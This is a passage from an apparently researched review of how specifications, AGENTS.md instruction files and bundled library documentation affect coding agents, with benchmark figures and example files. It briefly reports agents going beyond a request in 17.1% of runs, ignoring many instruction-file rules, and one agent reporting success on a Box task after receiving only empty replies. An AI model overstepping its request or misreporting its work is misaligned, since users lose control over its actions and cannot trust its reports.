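An outdated document can do harm because agents tend to follow it. Abdo and Brom cite *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026), which reports an experiment with 320 runs of Claude Code and Codex. When no other instruction corrected the stale file, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed it rather than the existing code. The experiment tested instruction files, but an agent might well treat an old specification the same way.

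Detecting a disagreement between a specification and its tests or code is easier than settling it. *The Rise of Spec Driven Development* (2026) describes whenwords, a software library published only as a written specification and a set of tests, which an agent uses to generate the code. A reader noticed that the specification required rounding up in several situations where three of the tests required rounding down. No program can satisfy both, so someone has to decide which is right. Agents are also still unreliable at checking code against a specification. One toolmaker told Agarwal and colleagues that a command for doing this worked about half the time.

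Ten of the interviewees keep their specification up to date, six keep a growing record of changes, and three discard the specification once the code exists. Discarding it is sensible for a small project if the developer first turns the acceptance criteria into tests, but the reasons for a decision are lost unless they are recorded elsewhere, for example in an issue tracker. Keeping the files doesn't necessarily preserve the reasons either, because most archived changes are agent-written descriptions of what changed, not why.

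### What developers gain and what they pay

Eighteen of the 21 interviewees said that specifications made agents more reliable. They said the code was better and needed less debugging and rework, and that agents could handle longer tasks with less supervision. But models were also improving quickly when they adopted specifications, so they could not separate the two effects. One thought the gain came largely from better models. Another found direct prompting much better than a detailed plan.

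The most careful user account comes from a team on Reddit that compared spec-driven work with direct prompting. The spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." That doesn't rule out an improvement, especially since the result comes from a single team.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents received different specifications of the same tasks. Careful specification substantially reduced the number of tokens they used on some tasks. This is compatible with the team's experience, because a clear task description can save an agent some searching, while a full procedure with several documents costs more than it saves. Several interviewees also said that long, agent-written specifications were tiring to read.

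Drafting a specification helps developers work out what they want, a benefit that doesn't depend on the agent. One interviewee reads the agent's draft while asking "is that what I want?" The agent's questions and mistakes reveal decisions that the developer hasn't made yet. In a few companies, specifications also helped colleagues who don't program follow the work, though most of the toolmakers described such collaboration as a goal rather than something they had observed.

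Even clear intent at the start does not guarantee working software. *Everything but the Software* (Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin, 2026) describes a project in which Servera Bondroit spent weeks refining the requirements with agents. An early prototype already had working sign-in when a group of agents began rebuilding the application from a formal list of more than 180 issues. The agents completed 47 of them in five days, and the automated checks were passing, but Servera Bondroit could not sign in to the new application. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin propose having a staff member sign in and complete one real task before the agents start the next stage.

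### What a controlled comparison would need

Hill's *Does Spec-Driven Development Reduce Defects?* (2026) compares changes made with and without a specification, using 88,052 pull requests from 119 open-source repositories. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Hill identifies spec-driven work by signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document, or structured requirements in the pull request's description. By that definition, work can be spec-driven even if the developer has never used Spec Kit or written a `spec.md`. The study therefore addresses the broader question of whether documenting changes reduces defects, and it can't show whether the files created by tools like Spec Kit do so.

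Any such comparison also has to account for differences between developers and between tasks. Someone who links issues and writes careful descriptions probably tests more carefully too. Developers also tend to write specifications for large features, which give them more opportunities for mistakes. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) faces the same difficulty when it tests whether repositories with better specifications need fewer bug fixes, because a good specification may only be a sign of a good team.

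An experiment can avoid this by assigning the conditions at random. Agarwal and colleagues propose three:

| Condition | Developer writes a specification | Agent receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Provided | Yes | Yes |
| Withheld | Yes | No |
| None | No | No |

The developer directs the agent as usual in all three conditions: the agent receives the specification, the developer writes one but withholds it, or there is none. If results are better when the agent receives the specification than when it is withheld, the document itself helps the agent. If results are better with a withheld specification than with none, writing it helped the developer give better instructions. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from the writing. If so, any other planning would help as much, including Claude Code's built-in plan mode, and developers would have less reason to maintain the specification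 files.

The model, the agent software and the tasks should be the same in every condition. Different developers would have to attempt the same task, because someone who has written a specification can't forget it before trying again without one. Researchers should judge the results with held-out tests written before the experiment, so that the tests don't favor the details of any one specification. They should also count the time spent writing and reading. To learn whether a lasting specification is worth maintaining, they would also need to follow each project through later changes.

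Such an experiment needs many people. If specifications raised the share of successful tasks from 60% to 70%, researchers would need about 350 independent attempts per condition, or more than 1,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial with a dozen developers could easily miss it.

Existing experiments partly answer the question. *WiseSpec* (2026) compares a requirements-driven agent with Claude Code and two other agents on 100 tasks from each of three versions of SWE-bench. WiseSpec had the best results on all three versions with both models used in the main comparison, but it is a different agent, so other parts of its design may explain the gain. The SWE-CoWork experiment that gave models all the requirements at the start is closer to a fair test of complete information. Providing the requirements this way raised the share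 of tests passed but not the number of assignments completed.

The cleanest comparison covers only one part of a specification, the statement of what is out of scope. Abdo and Brom describe a pilot from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu and colleagues, 2026) that used 76 pairs of scenarios. Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, received the same request with or without a final passage stating what it was authorized to do and what was out of scope. It went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs without the passage and in none with it. Qu and colleagues caution that a test with the passage measures whether the agent follows a written boundary, not whether it could have worked out the boundary for itself. A few lines on what is out of scope are therefore well worth including when the developer can write the boundary down, even in a prompt for a change too small to need a full specification.

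## Do repository instruction files help? The AGENTS.md experiments

A specification applies to one feature or one change. Many projects also have rules for every task, such as which command runs the tests and which folders an agent must leave alone. Developers keep these rules with the code in an *instruction file*, which the agent software loads when it starts work. Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md, while Codex, OpenCode and many others look for AGENTS.md. According to Osmani's *Lesson 15*, OpenAI, Google and three makers of coding tools agreed on the AGENTS.md format in August 2025.

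Model makers recommend repository instruction files, and both Claude Code and Codex have an `/init` command that has the model write one. But in controlled experiments, the files have made little difference to the share of tasks agents solve. They do change how agents work, so their main use is probably to tell an agent about conventions it couldn't guess.

### What the files contain and how the model receives them

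*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3% of them. The median project's instructions run to 818 words. On average, just over half of the statements are rules, 30% describe the project, and the rest are references, such as commands and pointers to other files. About half of the projects tell the agent to check its work before declaring it done. Nearly three quarters of the instructions give no reason. About 16% of projects have text or headings typical of an `/init` command, so a model probably wrote at least the first draft.

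OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes the order in which Codex joins instruction files together. Codex starts with the developer's personal file, then goes from the project's root folder down to the folder where the developer launched it, taking at most one file from each. If the personal file specifies `npm test` and the file in the payments folder specifies `make test-payments`, the payments rule comes later in the combined text and should take precedence. Codex stops adding files when the total reaches 32 KiB, or roughly 5,000 words.

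Claude Code loads the instruction files in the working folder and every folder above it. It loads a subfolder's file only when the agent opens something there, and *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes similar behavior in OpenCode. Since September 2026 Claude Code can also read AGENTS.md, but by default only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in those folders. A private CLAUDE.local.md also counts, so a developer who adds one switches off the team's AGENTS.md, perhaps without noticing. A CLAUDE.md that contains only the line `@AGENTS.md` avoids this by importing AGENTS.md.

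The text then becomes part of what the model receives at every turn. Claude Code places it in a user message, after the agent software's instructions. Anthropic describes it as "context, not enforced configuration", meaning that the model usually tries to follow the rules but nothing stops it from breaking them.

### The experiment

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without instruction files on two sets of Python tasks. The first, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 tasks from 11 popular repositories. None of these repositories had an instruction file, so the researchers could test only model-written files there.

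To test instruction files written by developers, the researchers built a benchmark called CTXbench from 12 less popular repositories that had such files. They narrowed 5,694 pull requests down to 138 tasks. Small projects often merge changes without tests or a proper description, so an agent wrote both. The researchers checked that the new tests were fail-to-pass, as in SWE-bench, then reviewed them by hand and loosened those for 25 tasks, for example by no longer requiring an exact error message.

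Each agent attempted each task once under each condition:

- **No file.** The researchers removed any instruction file.
- **A model-written file.** The agent generated one with its own recommended command.
- **The developers' file.** The agent received the version in the repository just before the change. This was possible only on CTXbench.

On SWE-bench Lite, model-written files lowered the average resolution rate by about half a percentage point. These are the rates on CTXbench:

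| Agent software and model | No file | Model-written | Developers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Model-written files lowered scores by about 2 points on average, and developers' files raised them by about 2.4. Neither difference is statistically significant. The p-value for the developers' files is 0.21, so a difference at least this large would occur about a fifth of the time even if the files had no effect. Most of the gain from developers' files comes from Qwen, the weakest of the four models. The other three gained half a point on average.

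The only significant difference in resolution rate was between the two kinds of file (p = 0.038). Gloaguen and colleagues put the advantage of the developers' files at 7%, which is the relative difference between 62.0% and 57.8%. The absolute gap, 4.2 percentage points, is the number to compare with the 2.4. The evidence for this gap is modest too, because the researchers made four such comparisons, and a common correction for that would require a p-value below 0.0125.

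The effect on cost is much clearer. Model-written files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXbench. For developers' files the average increase was 19%. (The paper gives 19% as the maximum, but its own cost table shows an increase of about 42% for GPT-5.2.)

### Why the agents did more work without solving more tasks

The logs show that agents acted on the instruction files, at least when a file named a tool, which makes it less likely that the results came from agents ignoring the files. Agents used uv, a program that manages Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. They used tools specific to the repository 2.5 times per task when the file named them and less than 0.05 times otherwise.

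Agents also ran more tests, searched more and read more files with an instruction file. GPT-5.2 produced 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens with a model-written file. The length of the file had no clear effect on cost, so the expense seems to come mostly from the work the instructions cause. When the researchers deleted the section on testing from model-written files, GPT-5.2's cost per CTXbench task fell from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in the resolution rate.

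The extra exploration didn't bring agents to the right code any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps before an agent first touched a file that the real fix had changed. Instruction files did not meaningfully reduce that number, even though most model-written files and eight of the 12 developer-written files include an overview of the codebase. GPT-5.1 mini needed more steps with an instruction file, partly because it searched for the file and read it, sometimes several times, although the text was already in its context window.

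An overview probably adds little because the agent can get the same information from the README and the code. To test this, the researchers generated the files and then deleted all other documentation from the CTXbench repositories. Model-written files then improved results by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. A project with almost no documentation may therefore benefit from running `/init`.

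A smaller study, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the files can instead lower cost. Codex recreated 124 small pull requests from ten repositories, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and the median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens, although the median total, which includes input, rose by about 1%. The researchers checked a sample of 50 tasks to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, but didn't test whether the code was correct, so some of the time saved could be work left undone. It's still unclear why the two studies disagree. The effect on cost may depend on the file, since instructions that spare the agent some searching will save money and instructions that ask for more checks will add to the cost.

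### How large an effect could the experiments have missed?

"No significant difference" is a weak finding by itself, because a small or noisy experiment can produce it even when the effect is real. An *equivalence test* is more useful. It checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the file's effect is at least as large as some margin, such as 10 percentage points in either direction, whereas an ordinary test checks whether they contradict the assumption that the file has no effect.

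The researcher calculates a confidence interval for the difference and checks whether it lies entirely within the margin. Suppose one experiment gives an interval from −3 to +4 points and another gives −8 to +14. Neither result would be statistically significant in an ordinary test, because both intervals include zero, but only the first interval rules out a 10-point gain.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) used this approach with newer models, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The tasks came from merged pull requests in three Python repositories, 15 for Claude Code and 17 for Codex. Each agent tried each task three times with no instructions, three times with the whole AGENTS.md in the prompt, and three times with a set of wiki pages it could choose to consult. An attempt counted as successful if it passed hidden tests.

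| | No file | AGENTS.md in the prompt | Wiki pages on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Khatri averaged the three attempts at each task, then repeatedly resampled the tasks to see how much the differences varied. The resulting intervals were within 10 points in either direction for Claude Code and 15 for Codex.

These bounds are less reliable than they look because an agent usually passed a task every time or failed it every time, so only a few tasks could reveal any effect. Khatri's simulations suggest that an experiment of this size would miss a true 30-point effect 43% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri therefore calls the bounds descriptive.

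The larger experiment, by Gloaguen and colleagues, gives a tighter bound on the benefit of developers' files. Its p-value of 0.21 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to +6 points. That rules out an average gain of 10 points for those four agents, but not a gain of 5 points, for which many developers would happily pay 19% more per task.

Khatri also examined the near misses, where the agent failed only a few hidden tests. In one, the code had to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a request to fail and then tried again. In another, the agent knew the relevant rule from the code but wired up the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill at implementation, not knowledge of the repository. To test this, Khatri reran the two near misses that came closest to being about conventions, and the AGENTS.md did not improve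 the pass rate on either task with either agent.

### House rules that the tests don't cover

Both experiments measured success with tests of the code's behavior. A change can pass all of these tests even if it installs packages with the wrong tool or puts code in the wrong folder, and instruction files exist in large part to prevent such mistakes. Both experiments also used only Python, whose usual tools are well represented in the models' training data. Gloaguen and colleagues tested models from 2025.

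*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents follow such rules in real projects by comparing instruction files with commits that agents made while those files were in force. A model turned each checkable instruction into a small script, which the researchers ran on the relevant commits. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check this way, agents followed 54.4% in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in only some.

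These figures are rough. The median instruction had only three relevant commits, and one of the researchers checked 94 of the scripts and found that only 71.3% implemented their instruction correctly. Some of the faulty scripts treated an example in the instruction as the rule, which would make agents appear to follow instructions less often than they do. But 86% of the instructions with at least five relevant commits are still at one extreme or the other. The study also can't show that agents followed the rules because of the file, because an agent that copies the style of the surrounding code will follow many of them without reading them.

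The result is less favorable than Gloaguen and colleagues' conclusion that agents follow the files well. They based that conclusion mainly on which tools the agents ran, and using a named tool is among the easiest instructions to follow. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 121 tasks that scores compliance with a repository's norms separately from functional tests, which the earlier experiments did not do.

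### What to put in an instruction file

A good instruction file for a Python project could be as short as this:

```
# AGENTS.md

- Add packages with `uv add`, not `pip install`.
- The full test suite takes 25 minutes. While you work, run only the
  tests for what you changed, e.g. `uv run pytest tests/photos`.
  Run the full suite once before you finish.
- `api/generated/` is build output. Edit `api/schema.yaml` and run
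  `make api` instead.
- In the pull request, state which AI tool you are.
```

The first line names a tool that agents otherwise almost never use. The second resembles a warning in the AGENTS.md of opshin, one of Khatri's three repositories, where the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and finished about 23% sooner. That comparison covers only five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving, but the warning adds only one line. The third line prevents a plausible mistake. The fourth states a policy that no agent could guess, because projects disagree about it. Zarzycki found that rules on pull requests more often require disclosure of AI use, while rules on commit messages more often forbid crediting the AI.

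The example leaves out a tour of the folders, a list of dependencies and advice such as "write clean code". Anthropic's cleanup command for CLAUDE.md now proposes cutting directory layouts and architecture overviews, while keeping pitfalls, reasons and conventions that differ from a tool's defaults. This fits the experiments well. Descriptions of the code also go out of date, and Xu and Wu's experiment suggests that agents often follow a stale file rather than the code. Information that the model lacks and can't easily find is still worth including, such as documentation for a library that has changed since the model's training.

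Rules for contributors are worth including in AGENTS.md even if they are already in CONTRIBUTING.md. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), agents opened rule files other than the automatically loaded AGENTS.md in only 3.5% of runs.

There is less evidence on how to write the rules. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines and instructions specific enough to check, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly". Specific rules are sensible even if they don't help the agent, because developers can't tell whether it has obeyed a vague one. According to Zarzycki, layout hardly affected whether agents followed the instructions in the experiment reported in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), so it probably matters little.

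A rule that must always be followed shouldn't depend on the model. Claude Code supports *hooks*, commands that the agent software runs at a fixed point, such as after every edit, regardless of the model's output. A hook can run the formatter or block changes to `api/generated/`.

Most teams couldn't run enough tasks to learn whether their file raises the resolution rate, but they can add a rule when an agent makes the same mistake twice, then read the next five or ten changes to which the rule applies. Agents seem to follow most rules either always or never, so that should be enough to spot a rule they ignore. The developer can then reword it or replace it with a hook.

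## Supplying library documentation: the Next.js tests

A library is code that other people wrote for programs to use. Agents often misuse libraries because their knowledge of them is outdated. A model's training data ends at a date called its *training cut-off*, but maintainers keep renaming functions, removing parameters and moving modules after that date. A model can also lack knowledge of changes made before its cut-off, because much of the code it learned from predates them.

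In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to write a LangChain program that answers questions about a PDF. LangChain is a library for building applications on language models. The model wrote about 60 lines and chose suitable components, but three of its import statements gave the wrong locations for them, so the program couldn't run. For example, it imported the PDF reader from `langchain.document_loaders`, but current versions keep it in `langchain_community.document_loaders`.

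Mistakes with a library's *API*, the functions and settings it offers to other programs, come in three main kinds:

- **Outdated calls** worked in an earlier version, like the LangChain imports.
- **Invented calls** never worked. One model imported `OpenAIGym` from OpenAI's library, which contains nothing of that name.
- **Wrongly parameterized calls** use a real function but pass it something it doesn't accept. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, describe a call to `cubature`, a new SciPy function for computing integrals, that asked for the method `genz-malek`. SciPy's name for it is `genz-malik`.

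Majdoub and colleagues also checked 100 programs that models from Mistral, DeepSeek and others wrote for LangChain and similar fast-changing libraries. They found import errors in 84. Of the 228 errors, 93 gave the wrong path to something that exists, and 28 named something the model had invented. Programs that use more stable libraries would presumably have fewer errors.

### Vercel's test

Next.js is a website framework made by the hosting company Vercel. Version 16 has features that were missing from the models' training data, such as `'use cache'`, a marker that tells Next.js to store the result of a page or function and reuse it. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports a January 2026 experiment that compared ways of telling agents about such features.

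Vercel tested two ways to give a coding agent the Next.js documentation. One was a *skill*, a package of instructions and reference material that the agent can open when needed. Until then, only a short description of the skill takes up space in the context window. The other was an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, where the agent would always have it. Vercel expected the skill to work best. It checked whether the resulting website could be built, whether the code passed a linter (a program that flags suspicious code without running it), and whether the website passed tests of its behavior.

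| Set-up | Overall | Build | Linter | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% | 84% | 95% | 63% |
| Skill available | 53% | 84% | 89% | 58% |
| Skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% | 95% | 100% | 84% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In 56% of cases the agent never opened the skill. This can't fully explain why the skill didn't help, because the agent opened it in the other 44%. Perhaps it did so mainly on tasks it would have passed anyway.

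Adding an instruction to AGENTS.md to use the skill raised its use to over 95% of cases, but the results depended on the wording. When Vercel wrote "You MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first and paid too little attention to the project. On the `'use cache'` task, it wrote the page correctly but did not enable the feature in the project's configuration file. When told to explore the project first and then open the skill, the agent wrote the page correctly and enabled the feature.

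The index lists the documentation files in each folder, with a vertical bar at the start of each entry. A shortened version in the same format might look like this:

```
[Next.js Docs Index]|root: ./.next-docs
|01-app/03-api-reference/01-directives:{use-cache.mdx,...}
|01-app/03-api-reference/04-functions:{after.mdx,forbidden.mdx,...}
```

Suppose a developer asks for a slow product page to be stored and reused:

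1. The agent software loads AGENTS.md, so the index is in the context window from the start.
2. The model finds `use-cache.mdx` in the list, which may be its first sign that the feature exists.
3. The agent joins the root, folder and file name into a path and opens that one file.
4. It adds the marker to the page and switches the feature on in the configuration file.

Vercel's first version put about 40 KB of text in AGENTS.md. Vercel then cut this to an 8 KB index, and the score stayed at 100% because the agent could still open the full pages in the `.next-docs` folder.

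Vercel suggests the index did better because the agent no longer had to decide whether to look something up. That is only partly right, since the agent still has to open the correct page. The index also came with an instruction to prefer "retrieval-led reasoning" to what the model learned in training, and Vercel doesn't report testing that instruction alone. So it's unclear how much of the gain came from the list of files.

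The test was also small, and Vercel, which makes Next.js, ran it. Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks, but the percentages fit a set of 19, with overall scores of 10, 10, 15 and 19. If so, the index passed nine more tasks than no documentation did and lost none, which is very unlikely to be luck. It would lead the skill with an instruction by only four tasks. If those two set-ups were equally good and differed on four tasks, one of them would win all four about an eighth of the time. Vercel also chose features that the models didn't know, so the gain on ordinary website work would be smaller than 47 points.

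### Newer results, and documentation inside the package

Next.js publishes a table of results for many agents, with and without an AGENTS.md that gives access to the documentation. By November 2026, five of the 16 current agents passed every task without the file. Ten of the other 11 did better with it. These are some of the rows:

| Agent software and model | Without AGENTS.md | With AGENTS.md |
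|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 100% |
| OpenCode, Kimi K3 | 86% | 100% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Luna | 86% | 96% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 82% | 100% |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.7 Code | 75% | 93% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 28 tasks, so a difference of 7 points would be two tasks. The scores are also generous, because a task counts as passed if any of four attempts passes. *AI Agent Evaluations*, from the web framework Nuxt, lists first-try results separately, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a success rate of 97% there but a first-try rate of 84%.

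The table probably can't show whether the AGENTS.md file made any results worse either. According to its footnote, the AGENTS.md column shows the additional tasks that agents passed with the documentation. A task passed without the file therefore apparently stays counted even if the agent fails it with the file.

Older models gained more. In April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 43% (12 of 28 tasks) without the file and 75% (21 of 28) with it. Those 21 may well be all the tasks that existed at the time, since the table counts tasks added later as failures and eight of the older agents reached exactly 75%.

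*Ship bundled docs in next and generate AGENTS.md in create-next-app*, a Next.js code change from February 2026, copies the framework's documentation into the package that developers install. From version 16.2, the documentation is in the folder `node_modules/next/dist/docs/`, and upgrading the framework replaces it with the matching version. From version 16.3, the development server also adds a notice to AGENTS.md when it detects a coding agent. The notice is a paragraph that points to the documentation folder, and it takes the place of the 8 KB index. It begins "This is NOT the Next.js you know" and includes an instruction to read the relevant guide before writing code, according to the copy in Next.js's guide for agents.

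When it introduced the notice, Next.js withdrew its earlier skills that contained only facts about the framework. It kept and added skills for long procedures, such as moving an existing website to a new caching system. *test: add adoption skill evals* compared these skills with the bundled documentation, using Claude Opus 4.8. On one such migration, the agent met three of six criteria without help, three with the documentation and six with the skill. Only the agent with the skill recorded how the site behaved before the change and ran the same checks afterwards. Each set-up was run only once, so the evidence is weak, but the result is plausible because the skill gives the order of work, while the documentation explains a feature.

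### Independent evidence

A model can still write the wrong code when given the right documentation. Ashik and colleagues collected 270 changes to Python libraries such as NumPy and SciPy, all in versions released after December 2023, and tested 11 models with earlier training cut-offs. Each model had to write a short program that used the changed function. It received a brief note about the change, either alone or with the function's documentation.

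With only the note, 75% of the programs made some use of the new API, and 43% of those ran without an error. With the documentation, the figures were 93% and 66%. Multiplying each pair implies that the documentation nearly doubled the share of all programs that both used the new API and ran without an error, from about 32% to 62%.

Some models did not use the documentation they were given. For example, NumPy 2.0 introduced a function called `unique_values`, but GPT-4o mini, with the documentation in its prompt, called the older `unique` function and used `unique_values` as a variable name. Models had more trouble with changed parameters than with new or replaced functions, perhaps because they recognized the function's name and used it the old way. Asking the models to reason first and then check their program against the documentation raised the share of runnable programs from 66% to 74%.

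These results understate how well current agents would do. The models were mostly small, dated from 2023 or shortly after, and couldn't run their programs. Nearly half of the remaining crashes were unrelated to the changed API. Those were mostly things like syntax errors, which an agent would discover by running the code.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) reports that documentation helped agents most with an unfamiliar API. Nine models operated copies of four online services by writing and running commands. One of these, the file-storage service Box, introduced an API in July 2025 for "hubs", which group files together. Most of the models had earlier training cut-offs. Supplying Box's documentation raised the models' scores by 19.0 points on hub tasks and by 3.4 points on other Box tasks. The two strongest models gained about 31 points on hub tasks and nothing on the others.

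One task was to put some research files into a Box hub. Without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried Box's older "collections" instead, got empty replies and reported success anyway. With documentation, it created the hub, added the files and checked the contents.

Pysklo and colleagues also tried giving the agents the documentation for all four services at once, about 22,300 tokens. The average score was no better than with no documentation, and on Linear, a project management service, it was 4 points lower. But the share of tasks completed in full rose by about 7 points, as it did with only the relevant documentation. The evidence against surplus documentation is therefore weaker than it looks from the scores alone.

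Majdoub and colleagues built a system that lists the libraries a task needs, searches the web for their official documentation, and extracts import statements and short examples. A model then writes the program from these. The system compiles the program, installs missing packages, compares its library calls with the documentation, and sends any errors back for correction. On 300 tasks, it reduced library errors by 38% for GPT-5, 42% for DeepSeek-V3 and 55% for Mistral.

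Most of the reduction in library errors seems to have come from the documentation search. DeepSeek-V3 made 196 library errors when prompted directly, 114 with the full system, and 177 when only the documentation search was removed. The gain in working programs was more modest, from 81% to 85% for GPT-5. A program counted as working if it compiled and used its libraries properly, and the evaluation did not test whether it did what the task required.

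### Why this helps when general instruction files did not

General instruction files made little difference to how many tasks agents solved, probably because they mostly repeated what the agent could find in the repository. Arman and Molybog (2026) tested this explanation in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*. When they hid the source file that needed changing, supplying a detailed description of it raised the average share of tests passed from 8% to 71%. When the agent could read the source, a description did not help. In their largest comparison, agents resolved 33 of 58 issues without a description and 29 with one, a difference that could easily be chance.

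A small example shows that a useful description states what the code is meant to do. Arman and Molybog wrote a program that decides who may open a file by applying the first rule that matches. The intended policy was different in that rules have priorities, and a refusal overrides a permission at equal priority. Nothing in the code revealed this. A weak model asked to implement the policy failed all four times without documentation and succeeded all four times with a description that stated the policy. Documentation that OpenWiki, an automatic tool, generated from the code didn't help, because it accurately described the existing behavior instead of the intended policy.

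By this standard, documentation for a new API is worth supplying when the agent can't get the same facts elsewhere. The clearest case is an online service like Box, because its code runs on someone else's computers. But an agent can read the source of a library installed with the project, and agents now often do. *Update from Hell* (2026) examined 203 tasks in which agents had to upgrade a library. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 inspected the library's installed code in 180 of them and consulted documentation or release notes in 79. In one of the Next.js migration tests, an agent also worked out the new system from the package's internal files and never opened the documentation beside them.

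This, along with more recent training data, may be part of why the strongest agents no longer need the Next.js file. Source code is not a full substitute, though, because it contains a policy like the one in the file-access example only if someone has implemented it.

### What to supply, and where to put it

The documentation should match the version the project uses, which may be older than the latest one. An agent on an old version of Next.js can otherwise make the opposite mistake and use features that don't exist yet. If the library ships its documentation, AGENTS.md only has to point to it. If not, a developer can save the relevant pages in the repository and replace them at each upgrade. For an imaginary image library, the entry could be:

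```
- This project uses photolib 4.2. Version 4 changed how resizing works.
  Before you write code that calls photolib, look at how the project
  uses it, then read the matching page in `docs/photolib-4.2/`.
```

The entry names the change because an agent that doesn't know its knowledge is outdated has no reason to look anything up. This is also the best reason to keep the notice in a file that is always loaded. The documentation pages can stay on disk until the agent needs them. A skill suits a procedure that a developer starts deliberately, such as an upgrade.

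Short examples matter most in the documentation pages. In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, different kinds of information about 856 new or changed Python functions. They used only tasks the model had failed without help.

| Information supplied | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Explanation of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
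| The function's source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
| Everything | 71.4% |

Adding the parameters to the examples raised the pass rate from 61.2% to 71.4% for existing functions whose parameters had changed, but hardly helped for entirely new functions. Larger models also did better with examples than with a list of parameters. However, the largest model Liu and colleagues tested has only 32 billion parameters (here, the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading models are thought to have.

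Leading the agent to one page also helps. When Liu and colleagues replaced the correct information with the five closest matches from an automatic search, the pass rate fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. The search often missed the right function, but even when the function was among the five, the model did about 6 points worse than with the right information alone. An index with clear file names lets the agent choose a page without opening the rest.

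Before adding an entry about a changed feature, a developer can give the agent a small task that needs that feature. If the agent uses the current API correctly several times in a row, the project doesn't need the entry, at least until the library's next major version.

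## Finding code with a language server or with text search

Before an agent can change a function, it has to find the function and often everything that calls it. Agents mostly use text search for this, with programs such as grep and ripgrep that print every line containing a given word. Code editors use a *language server*, a program that analyzes code and responds to queries about it. Several kinds of agent software can now connect to language servers too, and this is usually promoted as a way to use fewer tokens. In the measurements so far, a language server helps an agent list every use of a function with a common name, but seems to make little difference to most other work.

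### One question, two kinds of answer

Suppose the developer of the photo app wants to add a parameter to its `resize` function, so every call to it has to change. A text search for "resize" might print this:

```
photos/images.py:12:def resize(photo, longest_side):
photos/upload.py:30:    # resize before saving, see R2
photos/upload.py:31:    saved = images.resize(photo, 1024)
photos/errors.py:9:    "Could not resize the photo."
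editor/window.py:48:    window.resize(800, 600)
```

Only line 31 of `upload.py` calls the function. The other matches are its definition, a comment, an error message and an unrelated function that resizes a window. The agent has to work out which is which, sometimes by opening the files.

A language server parses the code and keeps a table of what each name refers to, so it doesn't confuse the two `resize` functions. Other programs communicate with it through the Language Server Protocol, a standard from Microsoft that lets any editor use any language's server. This is the request for every use of a function, in the form that Dart's *LSP specification* gives:

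```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1,
  "method": "textDocument/references",
  "params": {
    "textDocument": { "uri": "file:///app/photos/images.py" },
    "position": { "line": 11, "character": 4 },
    "context": { "includeDeclaration": false } } }
```

The position picks out the name `resize` in its definition. Lines and characters count from zero, so line 11 is the twelfth. The server replies:

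```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1,
  "result": [
    { "uri": "file:///app/photos/upload.py",
      "range": { "start": { "line": 30, "character": 19 },
                 "end":   { "line": 30, "character": 25 } } } ] }
```

The list contains only the one real call, and it gives the call's file name and position but not its code. Microsoft's *Language Server Protocol* explains that file names and cursor positions are much simpler to standardize across languages than syntax trees. They suit an editor, which can open the file at that position, but a model still has to read the file to see what the call looks like.

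The protocol has similar requests for finding a definition and renaming a function, and it also carries error reports.

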